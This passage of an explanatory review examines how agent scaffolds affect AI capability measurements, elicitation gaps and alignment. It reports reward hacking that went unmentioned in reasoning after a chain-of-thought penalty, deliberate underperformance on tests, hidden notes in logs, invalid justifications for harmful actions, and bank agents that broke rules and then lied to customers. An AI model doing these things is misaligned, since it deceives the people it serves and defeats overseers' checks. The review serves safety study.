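Spending more did not reliably improve results either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in PI, at $4.66 per task, than in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94 per task.

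### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that how much a scaffold adds depends on the task. They compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode helped the mid-strength models most and made almost no difference to the strongest.

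The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, apparently because weaker models could not use its extra features. The strongest Qwen model scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 with OpenCode and 52.3 with Claude Code.

Hu and colleagues then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the two strongest models' scores by 3.5 to 4.6 points. Subagents (separate model calls with their own instructions) added 4.5 to 5.9 points when they had jobs specific to the task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Generic subagents for design or testing lowered the scores. Compressing the history also lowered them, probably because it threw away requirements the model needed later.

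Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Although the different tools complicate this comparison too, the results fit those of Hu and colleagues. The scaffold matters less as models master a type of task, but it still matters on harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, though they concede that future models might build the tools they need.

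### New problems, or the same ones more reliably?

A higher average score can mean that an agent solves problems it never solved before, or that it more often solves ones it already solved sometimes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving agents many attempts. Its measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a new scaffold raises pass@1 but not pass@64, the agent could already solve nearly as many problems with the old scaffold, but less often.

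One study had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a scaffold, kept the model's weights fixed, and selected the version that did best on validation tasks. On LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges in a case, the new scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy to 16 points above that of a 120-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold. When the models had 64 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the smaller model was 4 points behind. With its old scaffold, it had solved 53 of the 100 problems at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. Most of its gain in single-attempt accuracy came from the 49 problems it could already solve some of the time.

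Some problems did become solvable with the new scaffold. One question in the Wikipedia-based test HotpotQA was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold reused the original question as its second search and never found the right passage in 128 attempts, so the model never saw the fact it needed. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the passage 125 times, and the same model gave the right answer 122 times.

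Such cases were too rare to make up for a weaker model. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the new scaffolds raised coverage after 128 attempts from 70.7% to at most 73.2%, while a model four times the size reached 78.0%. The gain was larger on hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where coverage rose from 82.5% to as much as 92.1%. But the same model also reached 92.1% with its old scaffold when it could reason for longer.

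### Can training absorb a scaffold?

Developers already train models inside the agent loop, so a model may learn to do what a scaffold once did. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) examines whether there is a limit to this. In its central example, the task is to search a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, and decide whether any route leads from a start S to a target T.

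In the scaffolded version, the model answers only one kind of question: is there a link from this point to that one? Ordinary code does everything else. It keeps a visited set, which lists the points it has reached, and a frontier, which lists those it has reached but not yet explored. Suppose the links are S→A, S→C, A→B and B→T:

| Point explored | Questions for the model | Links found | Frontier afterwards |
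|---|---|---|---|
| S | S→A, S→B, S→C, S→T | S→A, S→C | A, C |
| A | A→B, A→T | A→B | C, B |
| C | C→T | None | B |
| B | B→T | B→T | Target reached |

The code skips points in the visited set, so it cannot get stuck in a loop. For *N* points, it needs at most *N*² questions, each a simple lookup. A model without the scaffold must process the whole graph and decide whether a route exists.

The proof relies on a known limit of transformers, the type of network behind these models. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, the problems a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. If NL is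 not contained in TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven, no such transformer can find routes in every graph.

A short chain of thought does not overcome the limit. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of possible chains is polynomial, and a TC⁰ circuit can check them all in parallel. A longer chain can overcome the limit because the model can carry out more of the search in writing.

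Gai and colleagues found a similar gap on competition mathematics, where a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved about 31% of the problems by itself. With their scaffold, which called the model 64 times per problem to propose solutions and 21 times to merge them in stages, it solved 43.6%. They then trained the same model on records of successful runs to write out the whole procedure in one pass, but its score levelled off at about 36%. Adjusting more of its weights barely helped, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same records closed the gap. A larger model is also better at mathematics to begin with, so this does not prove that it learned the scaffold's procedure.

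The effect of longer reasoning was clearer in a test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. Tiny models that learned to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a scaffold that checked each step. Models that learned to write out 19 or 20 steps did just as well without the scaffold.

The theorem applies only to a fixed model that must answer every case after very little reasoning, while today's models can reason at length and developers can make them larger. Gai and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning inside the loop, which is how developers usually teach these skills. But no amount of training can give a model the contents of a file it has not opened, so an agent will still need software to fetch that information.

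Training inside one scaffold could also make a model dependent on it. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The leading commercial models seem less dependent. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra did better on all three in at least one other company's scaffold than in OpenAI's Codex.

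## Do scaffolds or models drive the risks of AI agents, and are scaffolded agents easier to align?

The model is probably a larger source of danger than the scaffold, because it accounts for most of what an agent can do. But the scaffold can affect whether an agent follows rules. Every test of an agent also uses some scaffold, and a tester with a poor one can miss a dangerous ability. Developers rely partly on these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, so safety decisions have the same measurement problem as capability scores. In 2023 some researchers hoped scaffolds would make it easier to align agents, or get them to do what their developers intend. That hope has weakened, mainly because developers now train models to act as agents.

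### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capabilities a test brought out and those a better effort would have brought out. The gap matters for safety because a later user may have a better scaffold than the tester had.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals, now METR, wanted to know whether an agent could make money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and adapt when a plan failed. In an early study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, they built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, which they considered easier than surviving unaided in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

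Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the tests put no upper bound on a model's risk, because someone could still fine-tune the model or build it a better scaffold or better tools. They advised assessors to consider the most powerful agents anyone might build from a model, and to include future advances in scaffolding in their forecasts.

They also tested ability separately from willingness. When an agent refused a task as unethical, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one run, overseers overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. Overriding refusals gave some idea of what a malicious user could do after training the model to stop refusing.

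The same model can perform much better in one scaffold than in another. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified using a simple scaffold with two shells and a file editor. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Some of that 29-point gain would not carry over to other work, because the top scaffolds often use more compute and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing tests.

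A small gap in scores between simple and well-tuned scaffolds may only mean that few people have tried to improve the scaffolds. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would score 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with a well-tuned one. They thought the forecasts were close because developers had put far less effort into that benchmark.

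Evaluators can allow for the gap with a safety margin, acting before a test score reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any agent that can solve 50% of a set of tasks. A tester measures 33% and clears the model, and then a user with a better scaffold gets 62%. To cover that 29-point gap, the developer would have to act at a measured score of 21%. Such a wide margin would also flag many harmless models, so it makes sense to test with a good scaffold and keep a smaller margin for any remaining gap.

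Testers differ in how much effort they put into eliciting a model's abilities. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. METR treated its results as lower bounds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and further sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It also covers models that deliberately underperform on tests, which a better scaffold might not correct.

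### Is there an overhang?

Some people in AI safety think that every leading model has large untapped abilities, a situation they call an overhang. Users discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it, through better prompts, better scaffolds and long study. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone has explored the last one, so current models probably have undiscovered abilities too.

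If that is right, capability thresholds are unsafe, because a model's untapped abilities may already be far beyond a threshold by the time a test shows that the model has crossed it. The problem is worse for models with public weights, because the developer cannot recall them after someone finds a better way to use them.

Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning has already achieved most of the easy gains, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. For messier work, they suggest setting a rough upper limit by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model could perform as well as it does on the tasks it was trained on.

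This reply is convincing for software repairs, where bare loops now do about as well as elaborate scaffolds, but less so for newer kinds of task, such as writing a whole program from scratch, where richer scaffolds still help the strongest models. Applying the suggested limit also requires judging which trained tasks are comparable to, say, running a business. Even some people who doubt that there is a growing overhang find it plausible that a moderate effort could make models much more useful for building biological weapons.

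Another reply is that waiting for a better model achieves more than improving a scaffold. METR's 2024 experiment suggested this, and so do later results on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that simple scaffolds would reach 54% by January 2026 and the best ones 87%. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the growing amount of compute models use when answering. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% in mini-swe-agent, which is even simpler than their scaffold. That beat both the simple-scaffold forecast and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result in its best public scaffold.

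That is good evidence about where progress comes from, but it does not make thresholds safe. A threshold fails if the elicitation gap is wider than the margin when the model is released, even if the next model will be better.

Researchers could measure the overhang by giving the best model from a year ago today's scaffolds and prompts and seeing how close it gets to today's best model. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison of improved scaffolds with larger models, and the scaffolds recovered only part of the difference. If that result holds more widely, the overhang from scaffolding is smaller than the step from one model generation to the next.

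The two sides also disagree about how much more compute per task would help a model. One sceptical estimate is that enormous spending might match a model from 6 to 12 months later, at a much higher price. The evidence is mixed. METR saw no noticeable gain when it gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, but AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarises a test by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that performance was still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens. Testers who stop at a small budget could miss what a well-funded attacker would get.

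### The case that scaffolds make alignment easier

The popularity of AutoGPT in 2023 gave some researchers hope that scaffolded models could be comparatively easy to align. Seth Herd's essay *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* argued for this view. A cognitive architecture is a design with separate parts for functions such as memory, planning and action. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, proposed a related approach called cognitive emulation, or CoEM. It wanted to build systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people could understand them and predict their limits.

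The argument that scaffolded agents are easier to align depends on where an agent's goals come from. A model might pursue a goal because it is imitating a person in its training text, because training rewarded it for getting results, or because a scaffold put the goal in its prompt. If the goal is in the prompt, people can read and change it. They can also read the plans and subgoals that the scaffold passes from one model call to the next. Each call does a small piece of work, and outside code can check the result before the agent acts on it.

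The agent in the earlier example had to fix a discount function, and its written goal was to make the program calculate the right price. If the model instead proposed changing the test to accept the wrong price of 190, a few lines of code in the scaffold could block that edit, because the agent has no reason to change the test file.

Supporters of this approach wanted agency to come from the scaffold rather than from training. They accepted fine-tuning a model to give truthful and helpful answers to individual questions, but opposed rewarding it for results over a whole task. Some were also wary of automated searches for the best scaffold on a fixed set of tasks, since a search might favour designs that pursue goals nobody wrote down.

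### Why the case has weakened

One objection is that overseers can read an agent's text and still misunderstand it. Words are ambiguous, and a model could come to rely on a meaning that its overseers do not see. A complicated scaffold also gives an agent more ways to behave unexpectedly. Suppose an agent has a small database for memory and can also read and write a second one meant for logs. It might start keeping notes in the logs, where nobody expects to find them. A designer who anticipates this can easily prevent it by removing the agent's permission to read the logs.

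Scaffolds can surprise their own designers in more ordinary ways too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a scaffold that split multiple-choice questions across several model calls. The scaffold left the answer options out of most of the calls, so in those calls the model treated the question as open-ended.

The more serious problem is that developers trained models to act as agents, because rewarding models for completing whole tasks produces better agents. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake systems that people build from their own knowledge. Supporters of readable agents proposed searching only among scaffolds that people can understand and accepting some loss of performance. But a company that does this may fall behind its competitors.

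A prompt still states the agent's goal, but much of how the agent pursues it now depends on the model's weights. A team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the main source of these properties, though the team did not want to extend its finding to other model families. Whichever stage of training produces them, people cannot read these properties in the weights as they can read a prompt.

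Today's models write out their reasoning, so part of the original case still holds. But a training run at Google showed how easily a developer can make that reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (satisfying the grader without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

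Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During the run, the model used words related to hacking 61% less, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, and openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

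Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that models sometimes give invalid justifications for harmful actions, and warned that this could make monitoring harder. Checks on the actions themselves are more robust. For example, a rule that stops an agent from editing test files works whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

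### Do scaffolds change measured safety?

Gringras tested six leading models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations in total. A ReAct loop and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance for treating scores as equivalent. The map-reduce scaffold, which split up the questions, lowered it by 7.3 points.

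Question format mattered more than most of the scaffolds. When Gringras removed the answer options from otherwise identical questions, the score rose by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 on sycophancy. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the higher scores do not show that the models became safer. In a further experiment where every model call included the whole question, the scaffold made almost no difference within either format.

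Losing the answer options probably contributed to the map-reduce result, but the open-ended format alone cannot explain it, because that format raised the scores for bias and sycophancy. The problem may be in the last step, where a model call has to convert the open-ended answers back into one of the options.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opposite changes like these partly cancel out in Gringras's overall finding that the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in results. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1%, but that figure doesn't show how the scaffold's effect compares with the model's. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) replayed a July 2026 incident from its own testing, newer Claude models behaved better, though they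 also said more often that they were being tested.

Gringras's benchmarks score answers to questions, but many of the risks of agents come from their actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents' actions in a simulated bank. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything the bank's rules required and nothing they forbade.

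| Harness | How it works | All four models | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool loop | The model calls one tool at a time, with the full manual in its prompt | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Pipeline | Code looks up the relevant facts before the model decides | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Policy by search | The model has to search for the rules | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
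| Long memory | The prompt also contains 80 harmless entries of customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Reviewer | A second call to the same model approves or blocks each action and message | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

The Qwen model ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference to the newer DeepSeek model. Huyut calls the evidence that harness effects differ between models suggestive, because the statistical test fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.07). Huyut tested mid-sized models with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

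The results with the reviewer give some support to the 2023 idea of checking each step. The reviewer cut the share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more permitted requests, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. But it did not help with the rule that gives customers 14 days to withdraw from a loan. Agents handled 66.7% of those cases correctly with or without it, probably because the reviewer made the same date errors as the agent. Ordinary code that counts the days would probably work better there than a second check by the same model.

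In 26% of violations, the agent also falsely told the customer that it had not taken the action. Someone who read only the conversation would have counted these cases as correct refusals, but the scaffold's log recorded the actions.
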